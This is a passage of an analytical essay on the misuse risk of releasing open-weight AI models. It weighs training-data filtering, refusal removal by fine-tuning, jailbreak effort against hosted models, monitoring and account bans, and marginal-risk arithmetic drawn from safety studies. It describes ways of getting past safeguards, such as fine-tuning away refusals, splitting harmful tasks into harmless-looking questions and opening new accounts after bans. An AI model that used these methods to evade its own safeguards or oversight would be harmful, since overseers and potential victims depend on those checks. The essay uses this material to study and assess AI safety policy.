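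As with refusals, one person who overcomes the data barrier can publish the result for everyone else. But a hobbyist with a free tool can no longer do this. It takes someone who has the missing expertise in biology or can get it, and such a person probably doesn't need much help from the model.

In some fields the missing data is public, and there the barrier more or less disappears. Maiwald and colleagues studied protein language models, which learn from sequences of amino acids in the way that chatbots learn from text, and which biologists use to predict things such as the effect of a mutation. Developers typically publish the weights of these models, and some leave viral data out of the training set as a precaution. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins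 and left their performance on other proteins mostly unchanged. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored almost all of the lost ability, at a cost of about $80 for the largest model. The researchers conclude that filtering isn't a robust safeguard by itself, and that it may also be necessary to control access to the data or to the models. (They measured skill with viral proteins and not the ability to cause harm, which nobody can yet infer from such scores.)

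Two groups have tried to make filtering more durable. O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach their filtered models false biology by also training them on documents that another AI model had rewritten with deliberate errors. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the biology test. The researchers suspect that the fake documents were close enough to real biology to help the models exploit weaknesses in the test.

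Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by working against the unwanted knowledge throughout pre-training. They filtered out medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and periodically adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting such text. Retraining one of their billion-parameter models to match an unfiltered model on medical papers then took over 20 times as much text as after filtering alone. That is a big improvement, though the amount of text needed may still be small.

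### When the knowledge arrives in the prompt

Users can bypass filtering without retraining the model, because it can use a fact it never learned if someone puts that fact in the prompt.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models answered sometimes from memory and sometimes with the relevant abstract provided. They did well with the abstract. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to draw answers from a scientific text, an ability any useful model needs. A model with a search tool could find such texts itself.

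Circuit breaking did better here because it interferes with the processing of dangerous material wherever it comes from. Adding it to a filtered model blocked the open-book answers. But it is a post-training defence, and fine-tuning removes it. Every defence and combination of defences failed against fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt.

How much this matters depends on what the search adds. O'Brien and colleagues observe that if a model can find the information online, so can its user, so the model may contribute little. That seems right for a simple fact, but less so for a long project, where the hard part is knowing what to look for and which sources to trust. Human experts search their own subjects better than novices do. Casper and colleagues suggest that the same may hold for models, so that a filtered model with a search engine would still do worse than an unfiltered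 one, but they knew of no direct test in large models. The open-book result shows that filtering can't keep a model from discussing a subject, but without such a test it's unclear whether filtering makes the model a worse guide to it.

### Which domains filtering suits

Biology was a favourable case for filtering because the dangerous knowledge consists of precise facts that appear in a small, recognisable portion of the training data, and most users never need them. Casper and colleagues conclude from the studies so far that filtering can build a more durable safeguard when it removes material on a whole science or branch of engineering, but not when it targets niche scientific topics or simpler tendencies, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

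Toxic language is the clearest contrast. Two other research groups trained models on data without toxic or harmful text and then gave them safety training, but these models were sometimes easier to manipulate with prompts than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues ran further tests on one group's models, the filtered versions didn't consistently resist fine-tuning any better either. They hypothesize that filtering works on knowledge but not on propensities. Any model that has learned English from the internet has learned enough to write an insult, but it can't reconstruct an obscure laboratory result that it has never read.

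In other domains the dangerous skill is also the useful one. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) describes about the most precise filtering so far, which removes individual words and phrases where earlier filters discarded whole documents. Rathi and Radford used it to keep medical knowledge out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. The largest models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in subjects far from medicine, but they did get slightly worse at biology, even though it is a separate subject. Attack and defence in computer security are much harder to separate, so filtering out one would probably do more damage to the other.

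A model that can find flaws in a program for its owner can also find them for an attacker. Casper and colleagues list such dual-use abilities as an open problem for filtering, and Rathi and Radford concede that filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses. A developer could make a model useless for writing malware by removing all code from its training data, but few people would want that model. Persuasive writing looks even harder to filter, because propaganda and scam messages rely on the same control of tone and sense of audience as advertising, fundraising or job applications, and there is no separate body of text to remove.

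For such skills, Rathi and Radford propose that a developer could give the public a filtered model and let trusted users reach the full model through a hosted service. That may be sensible, but it still means withholding the full model's weights, as opponents of release recommend.

Premise 3 therefore holds for refusals, which tend to disappear in every domain together, but not for every safeguard. If the developer kept the relevant biology out of the training data, a model stripped of its refusals will answer questions about it but often be wrong, while remaining as good at code and persuasion as before. In the multiplier reading's formula, a filter that works reduces *h*, the harm that the stripped model could add, but only in the filtered domain. Step 5 also needs correcting, because release makes the model available without refusals for every use, but not necessarily with every capability.

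### Does filtering work on the largest models?

An obvious objection is that all of this evidence comes from small models. The models in *Deep Ignorance* are about one-sixtieth the size of the largest Llama 3 model and were trained on 550 billion tokens, whereas developers of leading models use trillions. If filtering fails at full scale, it can't safeguard the releases that people worry about most.

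Within the range of sizes researchers have tested, filtering training data has been more effective in larger models. Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model would have needed about 7,000 times less computing to match their largest filtered model on medical text, and this gap grew steadily with size. Maiwald and colleagues found the same trend in protein models, which they explain by unfiltered models improving faster with size on the filtered subject than filtered models do. They also cite a study that reports the trend in language models with up to 5 billion parameters.

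Nobody knows whether this trend will continue. Rathi and Radford warn that it could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that always slip through the filter, or from a handful supplied in the prompt. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from stray phrases in documents otherwise in English. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their filter, even a slight increase in errors made it significantly less effective.

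Larger models might also be easier to retrain, and the evidence on this conflicts. Bigger models needed less retraining relative to their original training in Rathi and Radford's experiments, while they needed more in the protein experiments. The total cost rose with size in the protein models, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become a substantial obstacle to retraining much larger ones. But the cost started at $80, so a hundredfold increase would bring it to $8,000, which would put off most hobbyists and hardly any professional teams.

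The one result from a much larger model is discouraging. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI researchers found a version of filtering ineffective on gpt-oss. They infer that filtering's effectiveness depends on how a developer does it. This is plausible but hard to check, because developers rarely disclose how much data they removed or how much computing they used for filtering. O'Brien and colleagues made the same complaint about companies that say they filter. A developer may also discover that a filter has failed only at the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again.

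The objection is right that developers can't yet rely on data filtering for large models. Anyone who cites filtered training data to justify releasing a leading model should have to show that the filtering worked on that model, by having capable people try to teach it the missing subject and by testing it with a search tool. But the objection doesn't restore premise 3. The claim that filtering is unproven on large models is weaker than the claim that safeguards can be removed in every domain, and the experiments on small models are already evidence against assuming that every safeguard is as easy to remove as a refusal.

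## How much better the safeguards of hosted models hold

Withholding a model's weights prevents misuse only if the safeguards on the hosted version work, and they often fail. People have got popular chatbots to help with serious crimes, and British government testers have got past the safeguards of every model they tried. Premise 4 requires only that hosted safeguards work appreciably better than whatever is left after release. Whether they do depends on what a user asks for and how long the user keeps trying. The advantage is also temporary, because open-weight models of similar ability have tended to appear within a year.

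### What a host can still do

A host can filter requests and answers, check identities, ban accounts, monitor use, fix its safeguards and withdraw the model. How much each measure matters depends on whether the user gives up after trying a harmful request once or twice, or keeps trying after every refusal.

Filters mainly stop casual users. If a separate program also checks the model's answers, someone who rewords a refused request once will probably still not get an answer. Bengio and colleagues consider filters effective against accidents and misuse, but vulnerable to some attacks. For instance, a persistent user may split a harmful task into questions that each look harmless.

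Identity checks and account bans also work best on casual users, who may not want their names attached to a harmful request and may not return after a ban. A persistent user can open another account or use somebody else's, though stricter identity checks make this harder.

Monitoring is more useful against persistent users. A novelist or a worried parent might ask one alarming question, but they would be unlikely to send two hundred variations of it after being refused. A host's records can also help investigators trace misuse to an account. Tse and colleagues list losing this ability among the misuse risks of releasing a model's weights. They add that a host can mark images or text as AI-generated when the model produces them, whereas people who run their own copy can leave the mark out.

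The host's ability to repair its safeguards probably hinders a persistent attacker most. When a host learns of a successful attack, it can change the model or its filters for every customer at once, and the attacker then has to find a different attack. The more widely people share an attack, the sooner the host is likely to hear of it.

Withdrawing a hosted model stops everyone who misuses it, whether casually or persistently. It also cuts off every honest customer, so a few people's misuse is unlikely to make a host do it.

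### Hosted safeguards fail too

The usual way around a hosted model's safeguards is a jailbreak, a prompt or series of prompts that gets the model to do what its developer trained it not to do. Jailbreaks can be as simple as a harmful request written as a poem, an example WXXI News mentions. Developers train their models to resist known attacks, but attackers keep finding new ones. Bengio and colleagues describe a project in which members of the public contributed more than 60,000 different successful attacks on leading models.

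According to WXXI News, people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence and to generate deepfake child sexual abuse material, despite the chatbots' guardrails.

These cases show that hosted safeguards fail, but not whether they fail more often than those of open-weight models. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use the leading AI systems every week, so even a tiny failure rate would regularly produce new cases. Hosts are also better placed to notice misuse. Much of the evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks comes from AI companies' own security analyses. A count of known cases would therefore tend to make hosted models look worse, relative to open-weight models, than they are.

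A customer can attack the safety training itself if the host sells fine-tuning. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues used such a service to remove a hosted model's protections. Qi and colleagues had already weakened another hosted model's protections in a similar way. Customers can still fine-tune some hosted models, and Bengio and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example.

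The same kind of training defeats the safeguards of both hosted and open-weight models, but the two still differ because a host carries out the training on its own machines. It can test the altered model and delete it, and the customer never receives a copy to pass on. Toh and Jain conclude that a provider can detect and revoke an attack of this kind.

A host can detect the attack but won't necessarily do so. Even harmless examples can weaken refusals, so a host that only searched a customer's data for dangerous material would miss some cases. It would catch more by testing the finished model's refusals and by keeping its usual filters and monitoring around the customised version, which work whether or not the model still refuses. A host that did none of this would be selling access to a model with hardly any safeguards, although it could later withdraw that access.

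### Minutes for most requests, hours for biology

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) gives the most useful public figures on how much effort a jailbreak takes. Davies's team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has spent two years attacking leading models, and works with most of the big developers to fix what it finds. The team looks for universal jailbreaks, which consistently draw accurate, harmful help from a model over many exchanges. These are much harder to achieve than a single offensive reply. Davies compared models by how long the team took to break them, which he called a rough measure.

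| What differed | Easier case | Harder case |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart | About 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Type of request, on the same model | About 10 minutes for other harmful content | About 5 hours for biological misuse |
| Latest models from different companies | About 30 minutes | About 5 hours |

The increase from ten minutes to seven hours is the 40-fold improvement that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* announced in December 2025. According to AISI, the testers were looking for help with biological misuse, on which companies have concentrated their defences. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. The improvement is therefore weak evidence of how well safeguards block requests for help with malware, scams or harassment.

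A free tool can remove an open-weight model's refusals in a few minutes. For most kinds of harmful request, an expert can jailbreak a hosted model about as fast. In those domains, a hosted model's refusals add little protection by themselves, so premise 4 depends on monitoring, bans and repairs. For biological misuse, the best hosts also have safeguards that take an expert hours to bypass, which is a real obstacle to anyone who isn't an expert at jailbreaking and doesn't know one.

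Seven hours is still only a working day, and a well-funded group could repeat that effort many times. Davies expects attacks to grow more sophisticated along with the defences. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems, so the longer times in the table may already be out of date. But a criminal might need longer than AISI's testers if the host kept closing the accounts involved. Davies didn't discuss how much time account bans would add.

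Developers have published results for a related attack, prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read. Bengio and colleagues collected these results for major models released between May 2024 and August 2025. The share of attacks that succeeded within ten attempts fell over time but remained relatively high.

Davies says hosted models have become harder to jailbreak because companies deliberately invested in defenses, such as separate programs that flag harmful conversations and further training against attacks. In a competition that AISI ran with the company Grey Swan AI, more capable models were only slightly harder to attack, although Davies had once heard people predict that models would resist manipulation simply by becoming more intelligent. Hosting therefore lets a company defend its model but doesn't guarantee that it will, which may be why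 some of the latest models held out for five hours and others for thirty minutes.

Differences in how much effort developers put into safeguards also complicate comparisons with open-weight models. When AISI tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open-weight model, on hacking tasks in 2026, it occasionally refused but complied after the testers repeated the request a few times. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the safeguards on a model from Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, didn't block offensive cyber work at all. Some of the gap between these models and the best hosted ones therefore comes from how little these developers invested in refusals, and would remain if they had kept the weights private.

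A summary published alongside the talk states that open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than hosted ones. Davies did not give this figure in the talk. He said only that defenders had made much less progress where attackers can change the weights. A single ratio would also hide the difference between biology and other subjects.

Premise 4 is therefore strongest for biology, where filtering the training data also looks most promising as a safeguard for open-weight models. If filtering works on a leading model, its developer gives up less protection by releasing the weights than these jailbreaking times suggest. For malware or persuasion, where filtering does little, the developer mainly gives up the ability to monitor use and respond to misuse.

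### Who the difference stops

Bengio and colleagues also conclude that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from hosted ones. They add that many users will lack the skill or incentive to remove them, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors.

The point about skill has quickly weakened as automated removal and ready-made altered models have spread. The point about incentive holds up better. A firm that uses an open-weight model to sort invoices has no reason to care whether the model would refuse to write malware. The number of people able to use an altered model is therefore a poor guide to how many would misuse one.

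Hosting makes the most difference to people who want harmful help but have little skill. Experts can get past the safeguards of both hosted and open-weight models. Beginners can copy a public jailbreak, as AISI's testers did when they broke the older model in ten minutes, but it works on a hosted model only until the host fixes the flaw. An open-weight model can be used indefinitely once its safeguards are removed.

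Bengio and colleagues think that taking a model down from the hosting sites Hugging Face and GitHub is a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though a motivated one can find a copy elsewhere.

Releasing one model can also weaken the safeguards of another. If an open-weight model is similar to a hosted one, attackers can search it for flaws that both may share, without being monitored by a host. Bengio and colleagues note that such flaws are harder to find by using the hosted model alone.

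### How quickly open-weight models catch up

Once someone publishes the weights of a similarly capable model, people can get the same capability without safeguards, however well the host defends its own model. Researchers estimate how long this takes by checking when the best hosted models reached the level of today's best open-weight models.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into an index of general capability. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best hosted ones by an average of four months since January. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on its release in April, slightly less than the score of about 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had achieved five months earlier. In October 2025 Epoch AI had estimated the average lag at three months, so the gap hasn't been closing on this measure.

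Four months may understate the gap. The average difference was 8 points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two models OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that is also true of Epoch's index, the real lag is closer to eight months.

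AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) gives more detailed evidence for computer security. AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, V4-Pro and Z.AI's GLM-5.2, on 70 short tasks ranging from novice to expert level. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models released four months before it, and V4-Pro about as well as one released five months before it.

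AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, released just under seven months earlier. AISI concludes from these results that open-weight models trail by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its 2025 tests. That range slightly understates V4-Pro's lag. On the network attack, V4-Pro did worse than a hosted model that was released seven months earlier and hadn't been among the best at hacking.

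AISI warns that its results don't support conclusions about any other capability. It also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It doesn't know whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability that two hosted models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

Other tests suggest that they hadn't done so by the summer. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but significantly behind the strongest American hosted models. The Decoder reported that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint test by AISI and CAISI but still trailed the American models by a wide margin. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3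 six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

The lag behind the leading models is longer for people who can only run a model at home. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of leading models within a year.

These figures show how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones, which is roughly how much time a company like OpenAI or Anthropic gains by withholding its weights. A company that competes with other open-weight developers may gain far less. Z.AI released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and Moonshot announced that it would publish the more capable Kimi K3 at the end of July. If Z.AI had kept its model private, it might have delayed open access to that level of hacking ability by little more than a month. A government or group of governments that could stop all such releases would gain much more time, because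 the lag stays short only while somebody keeps publishing weights.

Theft of a model's weights could shorten the delay. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers.

### When a delay of months helps

A lag of a few months between hosted and open-weight models is most valuable when defenders can use it to remove an opportunity for harm, and software is the best example. AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the strongest hosted models to prepare before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. If hosted models stay ahead, defenders get a new head start with each generation. Security researchers quoted by WXXI News likewise think that companies that use hosted models to find and patch flaws may keep an edge over attackers who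 use open-weight models.

But a patch protects only the people who install it, and it can show attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. The attacks worked on six Firefox releases and cost about $1,000 each. Several months is plenty of time to start delivering browser updates faster, but it may be far too short for a hospital that depends on old equipment. A critic of open release quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* similarly said that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware gang can.

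A short delay does less good against harms that nobody can patch. The defences Bengio and colleagues list against fabricated images and manipulation include media literacy programmes and software that detects AI-generated content. Teaching the public takes a long time, and they describe the detection software as nascent. Withholding the weights for six months would therefore mostly postpone the harm. It would spare the people who would have suffered in the meantime, but everyone else would wait six months for the benefits of the release.

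Biology is the hardest case to judge. Hosts defend their models best there, so withholding the weights preserves the most protection while it lasts. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, building networks that detect outbreaks early, and stockpiling vaccines would also help, but some of these preparations could take years. A lag of half a year would cover only a small part of that time. The lag in biology may not be half a year, though, because Epoch's index measures general capability and AISI's estimate applies only to hacking.

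## Removal as a multiplier of harm in particular domains

Withholding a model's weights stops some misuse and delays more, but how much harm this prevents depends on what people would have done with the model. This is the basis for treating the removal of safeguards as a multiplier of harm.

The best argument for this reading is that equally easy removal can have very different consequences. Suppose people can strip the safeguards from either an image generator or a small chatbot in ten minutes. The altered image generator lets a teenager make fake nude pictures of a classmate, while the altered chatbot gives a would-be poisoner only what any toxicology reference contains. Since removal was equally quick in both cases, the difference in harm must come from what each model lets people do.

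The multiplier reading can support strict limits on release. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because more people can alter it and the developer can't exclude anyone. A model could therefore be safe enough to host but too dangerous to release. Release is still a multiplier in this argument, because it makes harm worse only if the model has the dangerous capability.

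### Six steps to marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a method. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many uses, and the paper covers image generators as well as language models.) Its 25 authors included academics and staff of companies with a stake in the answer, such as Meta and Hugging Face. They borrowed from threat modelling in computer security, in which analysts work out who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to defend. For each kind of misuse, the analyst should:

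1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how much of the harm already happens without open-weight models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and criminal law, and how well they work.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm, compared with hosted models or older technology.
5. Judge how easily people could defend against the addition, perhaps with the help of AI.
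6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Removability bears mainly on step 4. An analyst comparing release with hosting has to ask how well the hosted safeguards work, and Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that hosting is safer. Step 5 is easy to forget, but it matters because a release that makes phishing emails easier to write may do little damage if email providers can adapt their filters in time.

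To see how well existing research met this standard, they picked one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse. Only the study on child sexual abuse material covered every step. It found that computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on the forums it examined, and that most of those images came from the Stable Diffusion family of open-weight image generators. It then described how an increase in such images would affect abused children, moderators and police. The studies of voice-cloning scams and non-consensual intimate imagery had some evidence of marginal risk, while those on targeted phishing, malware, disinformation and biological weapons had none.

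Kapoor and colleagues stress that a gap in a study doesn't make the study wrong. Their survey also covers only one study per domain, so it shows little about the rest of the literature. But the gaps were large. The biological study didn't compare the model's answers with what was already on the internet. The disinformation study showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to write, but left out the cost of distributing it, which probably matters more.

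They also worked through two cases themselves. For software that automatically finds security flaws, they judged the marginal risk to be low. Attackers had used such tools for years, defenders could use the new ones too, and a host would struggle to tell attackers from defenders, because asking a model to find a flaw isn't misuse in itself. ChatGPT and Llama 2 both spotted the problem when shown the same piece of vulnerable code. For fake intimate images, they judged the risk to be considerable. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but an open-weight image generator could be adapted to a specific person and then used by people with no expertise. Some of these generators run on a phone, and victims had already come forward.

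The first of those verdicts depended on assumptions that now look weaker. Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attack and defence wouldn't change dramatically. GLM-5.3 has since produced working attacks from Firefox's security fixes. Although this skill is related to the one they assessed rather than identical to it, anyone who wants to rely on the 2024 verdict should redo the analysis.

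The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described a high-level consensus that people should judge the risks of openness by marginal risk. But Tse and colleagues complain that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing alternatives. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2026 that it remained unclear how much risk open-weight models would add beyond that of hosted models.

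### The arithmetic

The framework doesn't produce a number, but the core of the multiplier reading fits on one line. For each domain,

added harm = attempts × added harm per unblocked attempt × (share blocked when hosted − share blocked after release)

The first two terms multiply to give *h*, the harm without safeguards. The bracket is *s*, the share of that harm that safeguards stop, adjusted for attempts that still fail after release. A few attempts will fail because some people download the original model, get a refusal and give up.

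As an invented example, suppose people make 1,000 attempts at some kind of misuse. If safeguards block 90% of them while the model is hosted and 10% after release, 100 attempts get through on the hosted model and 900 after release, which is nine times as many. If safeguards on the hosted model block only 50%, 500 get through, and release lets through only 1.8 times as many. A 50% block rate is plausible for determined users. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites tests in which sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten tries.

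The ratio is a poor guide to the added harm, however. If the hosted safeguards block 50% of attempts instead of 90%, the ratio falls by a factor of five, but the number of extra attempts that get through only halves, from 800 to 400. If they block 99%, the ratio rises from 9 to 90, but the extra attempts rise only from 800 to 890. An open-weight model reported to be "90 times less safe" could therefore add nearly the same harm as one reported to be "nine times less safe".

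If the model adds nothing to what people can already do, the second term is zero, so the product is also zero regardless of the blocking rates. The table shows this case and three others, all invented.

| Invented case | Attempts a year | Added harm per unblocked attempt | Blocked when hosted | Blocked after release | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scam messages | 1,000,000 | $10 | 50% | 10% | $4 million |
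| Biological attacks | 5 | $1 million | 90% | 10% | $4 million |
| Biological attacks, with a nearly equal open-weight model already public | 5 | $50,000 | 90% | 10% | $200,000 |
| Questions that any library could answer | 100,000 | $0 | 90% | 10% | $0 |

The scams and the biological attacks have the same estimated total, but the estimate for biological attacks is harder to check. The figure of $1 million per attempted biological attack assumes that a successful one would cost $1 billion and that the model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points. Almost every attempt would still fail. If the true increase were 1 percentage point, the total for biological attacks would be ten times as high, at $40 million. Researchers could check the scam estimate against complaints to banks and the police, but they have no similar record of biological attacks that would let them measure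 a difference as small as 0.1 points.

In the third row, attackers can already get most of the new model's help from another public model. If the two models were equally capable and equally easy to use, releasing the new one would give attackers no additional help, because anyone its host turned away could download the other.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

A developer can't observe before release how much harm each unblocked attempt would cause, but it can measure what an attacker could get the model to do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried this on gpt-oss-120b. The researchers objected to other developers' reporting of how often their models refused, because refusal rates describe only the published version. OpenAI's team instead took the role of an attacker and used the company's own best training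 methods.

The researchers imagined an adversary who could spend millions of dollars on computing and collect specialist data, but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals close to zero while leaving its general abilities intact. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking. They also trained the biology version to use a web browser better, because earlier OpenAI work had shown that browsing substantially raised scores on biology tests.

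The team compared the results with three open-weight models, DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking, and with OpenAI's hosted model o3. OpenAI had rated o3 below "High" in both fields. Under its safety policy, a model is rated High in biology if it gives novices meaningful extra help towards making known biological threats.

In biology, the maliciously trained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other three tests. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than R1 with a browser. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though often by a small margin. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On most tests, another open-weight model scored at or near the level of the ordinary gpt-oss without browsing.

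The hacking version's score on professional-level security puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. On simulated computer networks, every model in the comparison scored zero unless the team gave it hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as using time poorly or giving up too soon, which training in hacking did little to fix. This finding is already out of date. In 2026, the open-weight GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5 on a different simulated network attack.

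Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological capability already available, but not substantially. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that even the maliciously trained versions did not reach the High threshold. OpenAI then published the weights.

This is much better evidence than a refusal rate, but the comparison with o3 supports the decision less well than the comparison with other open-weight models. For biology, the team used a version of o3 that didn't refuse as a stand-in for what an attacker could get by jailbreaking the hosted model. This assumes hosted safeguards block nothing. If they block a good deal, few attackers can get o3's full help, and a released model slightly weaker than o3 could still add harm. The comparison with other open-weight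 models doesn't have this problem, because anyone could already download them.

That second comparison probably overstates how far gpt-oss was ahead, since the team didn't give its rivals the same malicious training. But the test may have understated the danger in other ways, because the training sets were fairly small, the software around the models was simple, and a real attacker might have done better by adding back scientific documents that OpenAI had filtered out. OpenAI had roughly halved several kinds of biological data in training, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology as a comparable hosted model trained on the full amount. The team took this as a sign that filtering hadn't easily improved safety, and perhaps that putting the data back wouldn't easily help an attacker either.

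### A term that is hard to measure

High scores on biology tests don't show that a model would help a novice in a laboratory. The ordinary gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below a leading model hosted by OpenAI on the test of practical knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), and the best models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. If those scores carried over to the laboratory, novices with such models should do far better than those without them.

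Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, the largest randomised trial of its kind. They recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory in summer 2025. The participants worked alone on five tasks, such as growing cells and assembling DNA, which together model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet but no language models. The others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3. The companies' safety classifiers were off, so the trial came close to measuring attempts that no safeguard blocked.

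The main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without them (6.6%). The difference is too small to show that the models made people better or worse at the tasks.

Other results pointed towards a modest benefit. The group with language models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. For example, 68.8% of that group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, and they did so about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues divided the work into smaller steps, more people in the group with language models had completed 21 of the 22 steps. Pooling all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that access to language models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

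That interval is very wide. If 10 novices in 100 would succeed at such a task with the internet alone, about 14 would succeed with a language model according to the central estimate, but the plausible range is 7 to 26. For this domain, the second term of the formula could be slightly negative or large enough to more than double the number of successes.

The interval is wide mainly because so few participants finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without language models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so its null result is weak evidence that the models don't help.

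The participants' behaviour suggests why good test scores didn't turn into finished experiments. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold a pipette. Two in five people in the language-model group never uploaded a picture of their work to a model, and more practised users might have got more help.

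In OpenAI's test, the maliciously trained gpt-oss was roughly level with o3 in biology. In the laboratory trial, people who had o3 and other leading models did little better than people who had only the internet. Together, these results suggest that gpt-oss added little for novices in 2025. They are weaker evidence about skilled people, whom the trial left out, or about later models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case, since users, models and the tools built around them keep improving.

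### Existing open models as a baseline

The trial and OpenAI's test measured added harm against different baselines. Hong and colleagues compared language models with an internet from which they had blocked all such models, while OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models that people could already use. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these a pre-AI and a post-AI baseline, and finds that developers' safety policies do not consistently specify which one they use.

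The choice of baseline can decide the result. Suppose ten developers release models in turn, each 10% more harmful than the one before. Every release looks minor against a post-AI baseline, but measured against a pre-AI baseline, the tenth model does about 2.4 times as much harm as the first. Wallace and colleagues saw this problem in their own method and advised developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because a series of releases could push open-weight models to a dangerous level without any single release making a clear difference.

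In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel criticize OpenAI's comparison as a moving target that the company applied under its own internal rules, without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar capability without presenting comparable tests. Each such release makes the next one look safer by comparison.

Some companies have written this reasoning into their policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes clauses that let a developer weaken its protections if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. GovAI thinks measuring marginal risk is generally sensible, but if several companies adopt such clauses, the least careful can set the standard for all. A forum post titled *marginal risk is bs* objects that developers should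 be coordinating to avoid unacceptable risks, and that deciding this way normalises a policy that exposes everyone to them.

These are good objections to using a post-AI baseline for every decision, but they don't show that a release can be harmful without adding harm in some domain. The right baseline depends on who is deciding. A developer can't recall its competitors' models, so it should include them in its baseline when it estimates what its own release would change. A government considering a rule for all developers should compare a world in which they all release their weights with one in which none do. The government may therefore find that a model is part of a serious problem even if its developer calculates that releasing it would add almost no harm.

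### When release changes the other terms

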